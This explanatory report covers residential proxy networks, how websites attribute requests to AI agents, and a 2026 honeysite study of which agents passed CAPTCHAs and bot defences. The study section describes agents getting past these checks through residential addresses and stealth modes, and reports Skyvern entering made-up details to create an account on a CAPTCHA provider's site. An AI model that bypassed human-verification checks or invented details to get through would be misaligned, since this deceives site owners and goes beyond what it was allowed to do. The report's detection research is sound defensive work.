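# Residential proxy networks and the attribution of AI agent actions on the web

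## What can a website tell about who sent a request?

A residential proxy network relays its customers' internet traffic through connections in ordinary homes, so a website receives what looks like a visit from a household, whoever sent it. Companies and criminals used these networks long before there were AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to do on websites to complete a user's task. Agents are a newer kind of automated visitor that fills in forms and buys things, and some of them arrive over home connections. This makes the old problem of attribution, or establishing who or what is behind a request, harder for site owners.

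"Who" can mean four things here, and they are easily confused. A site may want to know which connection a request came over (and so which device), which software sent it, which operator (the company or person behind the agent service) runs that software, or which user told the agent to act.

### One request to a shoe shop

Suppose a woman asks an agent to find waterproof boots in her size for under €120 and put a pair in the basket. It is a cloud agent, so its browser runs on a company's servers, nowhere near her flat. The browser asks a shop for its search page and then clicks around. The shop's server has this to go on:

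| What the shop receives | Who controls it | How hard it is to copy or change |
|---|---|---|
| IP address, and the network it belongs to | The network operator assigns it; the sender chooses the network | Hard to forge, easy to swap by sending from somewhere else |
| TLS handshake | The software that opens the encrypted connection | Altering it takes skill; running the same browser reproduces it |
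| User-Agent text | The client | Trivial, since it is a line of free text |
| Cookies | The shop issues them, the client stores them | Easy to delete, and possible to copy to another machine |
| Account login | The shop keeps the account, the user holds the password | Hard to guess, easy to hand to an agent or lose to a thief |
| Behaviour on the page | The agent's software and model | Possible to imitate, usually at some cost in speed |

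A server sends its response to the request's IP address. A client cannot simply invent an address, because the page would then go to somebody else. Addresses come in blocks, and public records show which network announces each block. A network run by a single operator is called an autonomous system and is identified by a number, its ASN. The website can therefore immediately look up whether a request came from a home internet provider or a cloud company's data centre.

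The TLS handshake, which sets up encryption, comes next. The client starts it by sending an unencrypted list of the methods it supports, and the content and order of that list vary with the software (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*). The list is part of a fingerprint, a set of traits by which a site can recognise software even if the software doesn't identify itself.

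The User-Agent is the request header in which a client names itself, and the client can write anything there. The bot-detection firm HUMAN Security compared the names that AI crawlers gave with the infrastructure their requests came from. According to its report *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), a significant portion of the requests made under the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity did not come from those services' infrastructure. A User-Agent can also be uninformative for an innocent reason. According to Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), an agent driving the Chromium browser may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

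Behaviour is the least conclusive of these clues. An agent that moves quickly through product pages and checks out may be working for a shopper or a fraudster, and HUMAN Security observes that the two kinds of agent can behave identically.

We can apply the four questions to the boots example by supposing that the agent is OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. When Fayolle and colleagues sent this agent to their test websites in early 2026, it always arrived from the infrastructure of Cloudflare, a company that hosts and protects websites. A shop that looked up the address would correctly identify the connection, but it would be wrong if it assumed that the network's owner also operated the agent. The agent's software was a version of Chromium, which many people and programs run. Even if the shop worked out that OpenAI was the operator, it would still know nothing about the woman, because other customers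 of the same agent arrive from the same network in the same browser.

A local agent, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension, runs on the user's own machine and connection. The website therefore gets the user's home IP address and, if the user has logged in, their name. But the network traffic gives no sign that an agent is at work, let alone whose agent it is. The login doesn't help, since it shows only that somebody had the password.

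Since July 2026, Cloudflare's bot directory has marked entries as "Direct" or "Intermediary" access, according to who can operate the bot. A site can use this label to tell when the company listed for a bot may not be the party giving the instructions, but not to identify that party.

### Rules that hang on an identifier

Site owners have a few simple ways to manage automated visitors. The oldest is robots.txt, a text file that names crawlers and lists the pages each should stay out of. Compliance is voluntary. Fayolle and colleagues tested twelve tools on a site with no other defence, and the file stopped only scrapy, a scraping program that obeys robots.txt by default. All six AI agents in the test got through.

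A site refuses requests from identifiers on its blocklist and admits those on its allowlist, often with privileges that other senders do not get. To add a bot to its list of verified bots, Cloudflare asks for either a published set of IP addresses with a stable User-Agent, or reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name for an address. It also asks for good behavior, such as a reasonable request rate. A rate limit caps the number of requests a site accepts from one identifier in a given time.

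These tools work only if an identifier stays with one party and belongs to nobody else. Under a limit of 100 requests an hour per IP address, a scraper that uses 50 addresses can make 5,000 requests an hour. An office of 400 people behind one address shares 100 requests, so if each person makes one request in that hour, 300 of them get an error. Blocklists have the same two problems, because an offender can switch to a new address and someone else can then be assigned the blocked one. Robots.txt identifies crawlers by name and relies on each crawler to check whether a rule applies to it.

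### Why the IP address became the default

Every request must carry an IP address, which the server can check before doing any other work and without any agreement with the client. No other clue in the table is as easy to use. Blocklists, rate limits and anomaly detection systems were therefore built on the assumption that one address stands for one accountable party, as *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed) describes.

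That assumption was already poor before AI agents appeared. The older address format, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, so internet providers put many customers behind one. Giotsas and Fayed write that a single IPv4 address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of users. Cloudflare gives the example of an apartment building whose residents all visit the same site. Their requests can reach it from one address in a burst that closely resembles bot traffic.

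Addresses also change users and owners. A home provider can give this week's address to a different customer next week. A company that buys a block of addresses may find that earlier owners have ruined its reputation, so Meunier and Major tell buyers to check the reputation before they pay. Cloud ranges can also appear on more than one company's list. The cloud platform publishes a range, an agent company that rents servers there publishes some of the same addresses, and little links the second list to the company actually using them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, says that an allowlist built on such ranges is out of date within a week.

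Some bot defences still judge a request by the reputation of its IP address, even when the sender is openly automated. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, Cloudflare's free bot defence let through cURL, a command-line tool that gives its own name in the User-Agent. The researchers had sent their requests from a university, and they concluded from their logs that the defence acted only against known data centres. Filtering by address in this way helps explain why anyone would pay to send traffic from a home.

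### Crawlers, fetchers and agents

Four kinds of AI traffic reach websites, and they leave different traces.

Bulk crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collect enormous numbers of pages to train models or build search indexes. Page fetchers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, retrieve one or a few pages when someone asks a chatbot a question. Neither kind needs a full browser. Fayolle and colleagues excluded ordinary chat assistants from their experiment because these typically fetched pages with simplified requests and ran none of the page's scripts, which made them trivial to detect.

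Cloud agents and local agents both run a browser, but their requests come from different addresses. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse, a personal agent that can fill in forms and complete purchases, gets its own virtual machine in the cloud, and that 99.3% of the Muse requests in a sample by the security firm DataDome came from cloud and content-delivery networks. Local agents, such as Claude for Chrome or the open-source OpenClaw, send requests from the user's own address.

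Operators are easiest for a site to identify when they use named crawlers and fetchers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each use separate bots for training, search and answering users' live questions, so a publisher can admit one and refuse another. Pogorelec notes that these controls do not cover agents that use a regular browser without the bot names.

The industry's labels do not match these distinctions very well. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) sorts AI traffic into Search, Training and Agent, with Agent covering both chat fetchers and browser agents. The label affects what gets blocked, since Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that from September 15, 2026, newly added sites would by default block Training and Agent traffic on pages that display ads. DataDome counts crawlers as "AI agent traffic".

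### How much of the traffic is automated

Bots now generate more web traffic than people, according to two estimates cited in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of webpage requests to bots in June 2026, and the security company Thales put the bot share at 53% in its 2026 report. Neither company measures the whole web. Cloudflare's network sits in front of more than 20% of it, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), while Thales measures the traffic of organisations it protects, where bots are concentrated.

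The choice of what to count matters even more. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's own data, bots made 35.49% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the difference from the share of page requests probably arises because a person's browser fetches images and scripts with each page, while a simple crawler fetches only the text. Definitions can also change. On September 24, the bot share jumped by about two points, on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated.

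Most of these bots aren't agents either. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the company's Rynne Whitnah attributes much of Cloudflare's total to the kind of scraping and indexing that has gone on for years. Her colleague Sandi Besen adds that one question to a research agent can trigger about 20 searches, so the number of requests doesn't reliably show how many people are behind them.

Agents that operate a real browser make up a tiny share of visitors, by the best estimate. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days to late November 2026 and classified 44% as bots and 0.2% as agents. Packer sells bot detection to a few dozen customers, who presumably signed up because they thought they had a bot problem, so the sample is neither large nor typical. It also includes only clients that run JavaScript, which leaves out most crawlers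 and page fetchers. DataDome's much larger counts also suggest that agents of this kind are rare. It logged nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter, half of them from two Meta crawlers. Pogorelec reports that agentic browsers made 58.2 million requests in September, which is under 1% of the "AI agent" requests in an average month of that quarter.

Agent traffic is growing very fast from that base. On the sites that HUMAN Security protects, it was 2.6 times as high in October 2026 as in September, and about eight times as high as in August. Muse, which Meta launched on September 8, accounted for 59% of the October traffic. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports these figures and also says that 1.9% of agent requests reached a checkout page. Packer cites a Microsoft study in which 25% of agent sessions reached one. The gap between these rates is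 smaller than it looks, because one shopping session contains many requests, of which perhaps only one or two are for a checkout page.

None of these firms can count an agent it fails to recognise. Osmonbekov explains that detection systems pick up traffic that declares itself or matches a known signature, and HUMAN Security lists the unreliability of declared identities as a limit of its own data. Traffic that falsely uses a well-known crawler's name can inflate that crawler's count. Agents are more likely to be undercounted, and the undercount should be largest for local agents and for cloud agents that route their traffic through home internet connections, since both can look like ordinary customers.

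## How does a residential proxy network hide the sender?

When someone sends a request through a residential proxy network, the request arrives from a household's IP address. Looking up that address gives accurate information about the household, not about the sender.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the operator of the boots agent sends its browser's requests through such a network. The exit node, the home device whose address the shop sees, is a television in a flat in Lyon.

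Before anyone looks for boots, an app on the television runs the proxy provider's code, which connects to one of the provider's servers, called a gateway, and keeps the connection open. The connection has to start inside the home because home routers normally refuse connections from outside. In *Beyond RTT*, Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues (2026) ran one provider's software on an emulated Android phone at intervals over 15 months and saw small packets pass about once a minute to keep the connection alive.

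The agent's browser then connects to a gateway as a paying customer and specifies which shop to reach. The gateway picks a home device, in Lyon if the customer asked for Lyon, and passes the request to it over the waiting connection. The television opens its own connection to the shop. The browser and the shop set up encryption through this chain, so the television copies the encrypted data back and forth but cannot read it.

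In *BADPASS*, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues confirmed this design on commercial networks in 2022. They sent requests to their own server, which never completed a connection. Their client still connected to the proxy provider, so there had to be two separate connections. The encrypted session, however, had the same identifier at both ends, so nobody in the middle was decrypting it.

Some providers add a relay that customers never see. *Resident Evil* (Mi, Feng and colleagues, 2019), the first large study of these networks, found back-end gateways between the customer-facing gateways and the home devices. Some of the back-end gateways had gained a reputation as malicious sites and the providers had dropped them, while the customer-facing gateways stayed clean and lasted a long time. All five networks in the study could also look up the site's domain name from the home device, so that query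 appeared to be local too.

Each party can log a different part of the journey:

| Party | What it can log | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy provider | The customer's account, payment and IP address; the site requested; the exit node; times and data volumes | The encrypted pages and passwords |
| Exit node | The addresses of the gateway and the site; times and data volumes | Who the customer is; the encrypted content |
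| Household's internet provider | The same two connections, and the subscriber's name | Who the customer is; the encrypted content |
| Website | The household's IP address; the TLS handshake of the customer's browser; everything the browser does on the site | The gateway and the customer's own address |

The shop still receives the TLS handshake of the agent's own browser, because the television only passes it along. The network therefore hides which device sent the request but not the browser's fingerprint.

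To follow the chain back, an investigator would start with the shop's log, which gives an address and a time. The home internet provider can match these to a subscriber in Lyon, who did nothing. The next clue is the television's other connection, the one to the gateway. An internet provider could find it: Ali and colleagues built a classifier that caught 98.08% of gateway connections, and 99.42% of those it flagged were real. (A script generated the ordinary household browsing in that test, so a real home might be harder.)

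Only the proxy provider can connect the gateway's traffic to a customer. How reliably its records identify customers depends on how well it checks them, and one seller in the study by Mi and colleagues did no background check and accepted bitcoin. Even complete records identify only the paying customer. In the boots example, that is the agent's operator, and only the operator could say which user asked for boots.

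### Changing addresses, and why a VPN is easier to spot

The customer chooses how long to keep a home IP address. With rotation, each request can leave through a different device. With a session, the customer stays on one exit node. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that sessions commonly last five or ten minutes. If the device goes offline, the gateway switches to another. Rotation suits a scraper collecting thousands of unrelated pages. An agent filling a shopping basket has more use for a session, since a shopper who appears to change city between clicks looks odd.

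A virtual private network (VPN) also replaces the customer's address, but usually with a data-centre address that many customers share. For *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026) connected through four major VPN services in 14 countries for three weeks and saw only 221 addresses. They used one fixed configuration per service and country, so the services surely have more. Still, a website can list 221 addresses. By contrast, Mi and colleagues recorded 6.18 million addresses from five residential networks in 2017. A cloud proxy is even easier to spot than a VPN because its address belongs to a hosting company.

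Residential proxy networks also differ from VPNs in how they handle connections, which matters for detection. A VPN forwards the customer's packets, so a single TCP connection (the basic link that carries web data) runs from the customer to the site. In a residential proxy network, the customer's TCP connection ends at the provider, and the home device opens another to the site.

### Where the exit nodes come from

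Many exit nodes come from apps whose purpose has nothing to do with proxies. Proxy providers pay developers to include a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code, in their apps. Unlike advertisements, the SDK earns money without appearing on the screen. Sutter (2026) reports in *Nearly Half of LG Smart TV Apps Are Laced with Proxies* that the security firm Spur scanned 6,038 apps for LG and Samsung televisions and found proxy SDKs in 2,058 of them, including clocks, solitaire and a fish tank. The share was more than 42% on LG's platform and more than a quarter on Samsung's, according to Krebs (2026) in *LG to Ban Residential Proxies from Smart TV Apps*. Keverenge (2026) notes in *Samsung follows LG in killing Smart TV apps* that Samsung had promoted one of the affected games as an Editor's Choice. Both manufacturers announced bans within weeks.

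Phones have had the same problem for years. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (Clark, Guan and Liao, 2026) describes a set of 3,781 Android apps containing the code of eight proxy providers. When the researchers looked for current versions in a third-party app store, four fifths of the apps were gone. Of the 212 they could still analyse, their classifier matched 65.6% to the same provider as before, and distinctive traces of the provider's SDK confirmed 93% of those matches. About 130 apps therefore still carried proxy code.

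An app store could use such a classifier to screen submissions, but its results would not be proof. It recognises the structure of code that unrelated apps share. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.950 at naming the right provider, but only 0.722 when the researchers tested it on apps with no version in the training data. When they set it to catch 95% of known proxy apps, it also assigned a provider to 5.2% of a separate collection of apps from Google's store.

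Other people install an app that pays them for "unused bandwidth", and the proxy provider sells access to their connection. Huang and colleagues ran such apps from three companies and found that the companies used the connections only as exit nodes. In *What I've Learned From 30 Days of Residential Proxy Data*, Quandt suggests that even small payments attract users in countries such as Brazil, India and Vietnam, while in the United States unlimited home internet plans make people feel that sharing costs them nothing.

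Some device owners never had a choice about joining a proxy network. TrendAI's *The Rise of Residential Proxies* describes providers in East Asia that obtain close to millions of exit nodes by selling pre-infected Android devices and exploiting weaknesses in the supply chains of cheap connected gadgets. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) also lists off-brand streaming boxes, digital picture frames and pirated video games. Botnets, which are collections of hijacked devices, can also become proxy networks. The operators of Aisuru, a botnet known for record-breaking attacks that flooded websites with traffic, had begun renting out its devices by October 2025, according to Krebs on Security.

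A few "residential" addresses don't come from homes. Proxy providers can rent blocks of addresses from internet companies, which Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* counts among the more legitimate sources. But the label is unreliable. In Castle's *Once again I bought the wrong proxies*, a researcher paid for addresses sold as belonging to internet providers, but many were registered to hosting and cloud companies.

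The sources disagree about how much of the supply of exit nodes is criminal. IST's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), a policy institute commentary, states that very few exit nodes contain malware and that most run seemingly normal software. Bitsight describes a massive hidden segment that depends entirely on hijacking. The sources probably differ partly because they define malware differently. For example, not all analysts class a fish-tank app with a proxy SDK as malware, since some consider the SDK a business model. Mi and colleagues identified 67 programs running on exit nodes, and antivirus tools classed 50 of them as malicious. Network measurements cannot settle the question because willing and unwitting hosts produce the same traffic. Ali and colleagues list telling them apart as an unsolved problem.

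### What did the household agree to?

Someone who installs a paid bandwidth-sharing app has at least agreed to sell something, and the regular payments remind them of it, whereas the owner of a digital picture frame that was infected before they bought it never agreed to anything.

Consent is hardest to judge when the proxy code is bundled into an app. buchodi (2026), in *The Smart TV in Your LivingRoom Is a Node*, analysed the SDK of Bright Data, one of the largest proxy providers, and describes it as turning a phone or television into an exit node with the user's consent. Sutter doubts that consent on a television means much, because a person clicks past a single prompt with a remote control during setup and the app keeps selling the connection long after they have forgotten it. Earlier research on phones, summarised by Clark and colleagues, found that the consent dialogs were often misleading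 or missing.

To give informed consent, people would also need to know what strangers do with their connection. Huang and colleagues recorded 116 million traffic flows, totaling three terabytes, at exit nodes they ran themselves. The traffic included spam to 2.29 million email addresses and suspicious visits to 73 sensitive websites, including government and military sites. Most traffic through exit nodes looks more ordinary. In the traffic that Ali and colleagues examined, common destinations included TikTok, Instagram and Walmart, and just under 5% of the domains had been flagged by at least one security vendor. That percentage is a poor measure of harm, because someone trying stolen passwords on a well-known shop's website is visiting a reputable domain.

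One person's decision to click affects everyone in the home. Whittaker warns that an internet provider may cut off a connection that strangers have abused, which takes the whole family offline. IST reports that the makers of the Kimwolf botnet used exit nodes to reach inside millions of home networks and take over vulnerable devices there. It seems doubtful that a prompt in a solitaire app could obtain consent for that.

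### One pool, many brands

The company that sells access often has no exit nodes of its own. Mi and colleagues bought access from a provider called IAPS Security and found that their requests came out through devices in the network of Luminati, now called Bright Data. IAPS skipped background checks, so a customer whom Luminati would have turned away could use Luminati's network by buying from IAPS. Resale also adds a step for an investigator. Luminati's records would lead to IAPS, which might be able to identify its customer only by a bitcoin payment.

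Residential proxy providers' address pools now routinely overlap. Quandt, who works for the address-data company IPinfo, found that 45% of residential proxy addresses appeared in more than one provider's pool over 30 days, and one address appeared in 75. Overlap alone doesn't prove that providers resell access to each other's addresses, because one device can run several sharing apps and an internet provider can put many homes behind one address. But those explanations don't seem to account for some of the later figures. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* reports that about nine in ten addresses in IPIDEA, a network that Google disrupted in January 2026, also appeared in supposedly competing networks.

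Advertised pool sizes are doubtful. Bright Data markets more than 400 million home IP addresses, according to buchodi, while Ali and colleagues give a figure of over 72 million for the same company. Quandt counted about 26 million across all the providers IPinfo tracked in a month, and only about a tenth of the addresses had been active in the previous 24 hours.

These numbers could all be true. One phone that gets a new address every day adds 30 addresses to a monthly total, and a provider that counts every address it has ever used will reach an enormous figure. Adding up the claims of several brands counts shared devices more than once. Outside observers undercount, because they record only the addresses that their own test requests pass through. Huang and colleagues needed 58.5 million requests to find 2.1 million addresses, or roughly 28 requests for each. The useful number for a site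 trying to limit requests is how many separate exit nodes a proxy customer can use at once, which no provider's headline figure gives.

### Finding exit nodes by buying access

The standard way to list exit nodes is to become a customer. Mi and colleagues sent 62 million requests through the five networks to web servers that they controlled. Each request went to a unique web address containing an identifier, the time and the provider's name. The server recorded the IP address each request came from, so the researchers knew that address was an exit node of the named provider. They spent $2,800 on subscriptions.

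At the time, public blocklists and threat-intelligence services had only 2.2% of the addresses. That finding is out of date, because companies now collect these addresses continuously and sell the results. IPinfo monitors more than 110 provider networks. The difficulty today is keeping the entries current. Quandt found that about 2% of the addresses dropped out each day and did not return within 30 days, so IPinfo lists each address with the date it was last seen and the share of days it was active.

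List-makers also depend on providers being willing to sell to them. Bright Data ended Chiapponi and colleagues' subscription two weeks into their experiment, and Huang and colleagues could not pass another company's background check. Strict customer checks help accountability, but they also keep researchers out.

### Finding them by timing

A website can also catch a relayed request without having seen the address before, by comparing two delays.

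Before any encryption, the shop's server and the device at the other end set up a TCP connection. The server sends a short message, which the television in Lyon acknowledges itself, and the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds. The server then sends its part of the TLS handshake. The television can't answer this, because the encryption is between the shop and the agent's browser. The message has to travel on through the gateway to a data centre on another continent, and the answer has to come back, so it arrives after 180 milliseconds.

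The difference is 180 − 20 = 160 milliseconds, the time for the extra trip between the television and the browser. If somebody in the flat visited the same shop on a laptop, both delays would be about 20 milliseconds and the difference would be close to zero.

Chiapponi and colleagues tested this on 92.7 million connections between 22 cloud machines around the world, some direct and others through four residential proxy networks. They treated any difference above 50 milliseconds as a sign of a proxy. The rule wrongly flagged 0.04% of direct connections and missed 1.93% of proxied ones, for an overall accuracy of 99.01%. Cloud machines have steadier connections than a phone on a train, so a shop would probably see a higher rate of false alarms among real customers.

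The method depends on distance. *CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) used a related comparison to detect VPNs, with the same 50-millisecond threshold. Only 63.9% of volunteers' VPN connections exceeded it. Across all the tests, the user was within 650 miles of the VPN server in about two thirds of the cases that fell below the threshold. Residential networks seem to benefit less from short distances. When Chiapponi and colleagues looked at clients and servers in the same location, in regions where a provider had many exit nodes, the rule missed only 0.78%, probably because requests still detour through the provider's own machines.

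Some relayed traffic escapes detection for other reasons. An ordinary VPN doesn't split the TCP connection, so the two delays match. They also match when a company's firewall decrypts employees' traffic, because the firewall answers both messages. Congestion can distort either measurement.

A more serious weakness is that a proxy provider controls the software on the exit node and can alter the timing of what it sends. When Ali and colleagues simulated this against the strongest classifier from Huang and colleagues, which used packet timing and size, the share of relayed connections it caught fell from 99% to 8%. They conclude that timing methods of this kind are unreliable against anyone who tries to evade them. That conclusion is less certain for the 50-millisecond rule, which times a later reply that normally has to come from the customer's own machine, because none of these studies tried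 the same manipulation on it. Ali and colleagues also had not observed any provider using such sophisticated evasion, perhaps because few defenders had given providers a reason to.

Ali and colleagues also built a detector for websites that uses many features of a connection's first 20 packets. It caught 98.15% of relayed connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of direct ones, but they did not test the website version against evasion. Even with so few errors, a large share of flags can be wrong when relayed connections are rare. In one test with 10 relayed connections and 2,000 direct ones, the detector caught all 10 but also flagged 4 direct ones, so more than a quarter of its flags were wrong. On a site where relayed connections are even rarer, most flags would be wrong.

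### The family is still using the address

The television shares its public address with the other devices on the flat's network. While it relays a request for boots, somebody in the next room may be ordering from the same shop, and the shop cannot tell the two requests apart by address. IST concludes that blocking residential addresses will almost certainly affect real users.

In some countries, blocking every address seen in a proxy pool is impractical. Quandt found that 19.6% of Saudi Telecom's addresses and 16% of those belonging to the Vietnamese provider VNPT had appeared in proxy pools within 30 days. A shop that blocked them all would turn away a large part of the public there, most of whom have never heard of a residential proxy.

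Timing has an advantage here because it applies to a connection rather than an address. A shop could accept the laptop's order and, a second later, challenge the request that came through the television.

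## Do AI agents use residential proxies, and do they get past defences?

At least two commercial AI agents appear to reach websites through home connections. Fayolle and colleagues found evidence of this when they built their own websites, sent agents to them, and recorded which agents got in and what traces they left.

### Ten websites about clocks

A honeysite is a website that exists only to attract and record bots. Each honeysite in this experiment showed a large clock, some text and a short form. A visit succeeded only if the agent submitted the form with a code the page had just generated and the cookie the site had set on arrival. An agent working from a stored copy of the page could not do this.

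One site had no defence, seven each had one kind, and two combined several. The researchers sent three simple download programs, three tools for scripting a browser, and six AI agents chosen for their popularity to the sites. They also visited the sites themselves for comparison. Between January 28 and February 24, 2026, they started 1,449 visits, 1,079 of them by agents. Of the 1,449 visits, 1,383 produced usable data.

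If an agent failed with ordinary instructions, the researchers could try a second prompt that allowed it to change its identifying traits and use outside CAPTCHA-solving services. These permissions did not improve the overall success rate.

### Where the agents seemed to be

Three of the agents ran in the cloud: ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern, and the hosted version of Browser Use, a tool that lets a language model control a browser. The researchers looked up every visitor's IP address with IPLocate, a service that labels addresses by type and reputation.

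| Agent | Networks (ASNs) | Addresses labelled as hosting | Addresses labelled as abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use, cloud | 35 | 2% | 2% |
| Browser Use, cloud, "stealth" mode | 3 | 98% | 98% |
| Skyvern | 34 | 1% | 0% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 1 | 88% | 14% |
| Local agents | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The researchers started 206 Skyvern visits, an average of about six per network. A shop that blocked the first visit's network would probably have stopped very few of the other visits.

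Browser Use and Skyvern both advertise residential proxies, and Fayolle and colleagues concluded that these explained the pattern. The researchers did not trace any request back through a home device, and address labels can be wrong, so the evidence is indirect. It is still fairly strong, because a company that only rented servers would have no obvious reason to appear in 34 networks.

The two-out-of-three figure for cloud agents does not generalise to agent traffic as a whole, because Muse, the busiest agent in HUMAN Security's October data, connects almost entirely from the cloud.

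### Local agents already have a home address

An agent on the user's own computer doesn't need a proxy, because it already uses the home connection. An extension such as Claude for Chrome can also use the cookies in the user's browser, so a shop may recognise a returning customer. In the experiment, the local agents' addresses looked exactly like those of the researchers' own visits.

A local agent's address leads to the right household, unlike a proxied address. The agent has only its user's connection, so a per-address rate limit can still slow it down. Residential proxies are therefore mainly useful to cloud operators and to scrapers that need many addresses.

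### Which defences stopped which agents

Three of the defences stopped none of the agents: robots.txt, a filter on User-Agent names, and Anubis, which makes the browser do a small calculation before it gets the page. Anubis stopped only the simple download programs, which cannot run the calculation.

The other four had mixed results. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 assesses visitors in the background, using signals such as cursor movements and cookies. Prosopo presents a CAPTCHA, a test that should be easy for people and hard for programs. Cloudflare's Turnstile examines the browser in the background. The last site combined two free Cloudflare features, Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots.

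| Agent | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Turnstile | Cloudflare's free features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (local) | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome (local) | Passed | Passed with one of two models | Passed | Passed |
| Browser Use (local) | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed |
| Browser Use (cloud) | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed |
| Browser Use (cloud, stealth) | Blocked | Blocked | Passed | Blocked |
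| Skyvern (cloud) | Blocked | Timed out | Passed | Passed |
| ChatGPT Agent (cloud) | Passed | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| Crawl4AI (local) | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Blocked |
| Crawl4AI (local, stealth) | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Passed |

Only OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome passed every defence, including both combinations. Claude for Chrome did so with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. With Opus 4.5, it found the right place to click in Prosopo's test but failed to click there.

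A pass means that an agent could get through, not that it always did. Claude for Chrome refused to solve Prosopo's test in 20 attempts, and OpenClaw refused once. Agents running Claude models sometimes cited safety guidelines against bypassing human-verification checks. Some of the protection therefore came from the model's training, which a site owner does not control.

Browser Use gives the best indication of how much a residential IP address helps. Its cloud version used residential addresses in ordinary mode and data-centre addresses in stealth mode. With the same model, Sonnet 4.5, ordinary mode passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's free features, while stealth mode failed both. The researchers found no notable difference between the browsers themselves, so the IP addresses probably account for the different results.

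Residential IP addresses didn't always get agents past bot tests, and weren't always needed. Skyvern failed reCAPTCHA v3 despite using residential addresses, and Prosopo's test stopped Browser Use whatever kind of address it used. ChatGPT Agent solved Prosopo's test while connecting from addresses that IPLocate mostly labelled as hosting.

The researchers attribute the weak result of Cloudflare's free features to their acting only against known data centres. This explanation fits most of the table, with two exceptions. Crawl4AI, a tool for extracting web content, was blocked even though it ran on the researchers' own machines, and ChatGPT Agent got through even though its addresses had a hosting label. The first exception might be because Block AI Bots works partly from lists of names and addresses. The second may have to do with ChatGPT Agent connecting through Cloudflare's own infrastructure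 and signing its requests.

In iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*, a Cloudflare spokesperson said that the company can examine millions of characteristics of crawling behaviour and recognise bots whatever address they use. The free features in this test could not do this, though Cloudflare's bot detection in general may be able to.

The two combined defences let in different sets of agents. The first combined robots.txt, name filtering, Prosopo and Anubis, and let in only OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5, and ChatGPT Agent. The second replaced Prosopo and Anubis with Cloudflare's tools. It stopped ChatGPT Agent but let in Skyvern and the local version of Browser Use, among others. Fayolle and colleagues point out that adding more CAPTCHAs would also annoy human visitors.

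Blocking an agent doesn't necessarily make it leave. Skyvern sometimes reloaded the page repeatedly, and in some cases went to Prosopo's own website and entered made-up details to create an account. ChatGPT Agent sometimes visited the other honeysites and clicked buttons on them when Turnstile held it up. A site owner who saw only the logs could easily mistake this for an attack, though the user had just asked the agent to fill in a form.

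### Stealth modes can attract attention

Several agent tools offer settings meant to make them harder to detect, but in this experiment the settings often had the opposite effect. Crawl4AI passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile with its stealth mode off but failed both with it on. The mode changed some of the browser's details and left others alone, producing combinations that real browsers rarely show. One setting reported a value that doesn't exist in the standard. Stealth mode did get Crawl4AI past Cloudflare's free features.

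Browser Use's stealth mode stopped using residential IP addresses. The researchers could not tell whether this was deliberate or a mistake.

Using a home IP address also leaves the rest of an agent's fingerprint unchanged. The researchers trained a classifier to name the tool behind each visit. It was right 59.6% of the time when it had only the IP address and network, and 80.6% when it also had the TLS handshake. Its accuracy was 93.1% with browser traits alone and 99.3% with everything together. Skyvern and ChatGPT Agent were the two easiest agents to recognise. Skyvern was the only tool that used Microsoft Edge, and its browser reported 32 processor cores, which few household computers have.

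The classifier would probably not reach 99.3% on a real shop's visitors. It was trained and tested on different visits from the same month and the same machines. All the local tools ran on two Linux laptops, and the researchers themselves made the 40 human visits used for comparison. A shop's customers use phones, Windows computers and Macs, and the researchers caution that their results may not hold for other hardware or browsers.

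The table of defences has similar limits. It covers six agents and two brands of CAPTCHA, mostly with default settings, and the local visits came from university addresses with good reputations. Several tools changed noticeably during the study, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. The experiment is good evidence that some agents could pass common defences in early 2026, but it gives no reliable success rate for agents today.

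The study also cannot show how often agents visit ordinary websites. The researchers left their honeysites open from January 8 to May 8, except during the weeks of active testing, and recorded all visitors. They found scrapers, search engines, AI crawlers and security scanners, but no clear match with any of the six agents, which isn't surprising because few people would send an agent to an obscure page about clocks.

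### Cloudflare and Perplexity disagree about a crawler

In a honeysite study, the researchers know which agent they sent to the site. Without that knowledge, even a company that sees a large part of the web's traffic can face a dispute over whose requests it has found.

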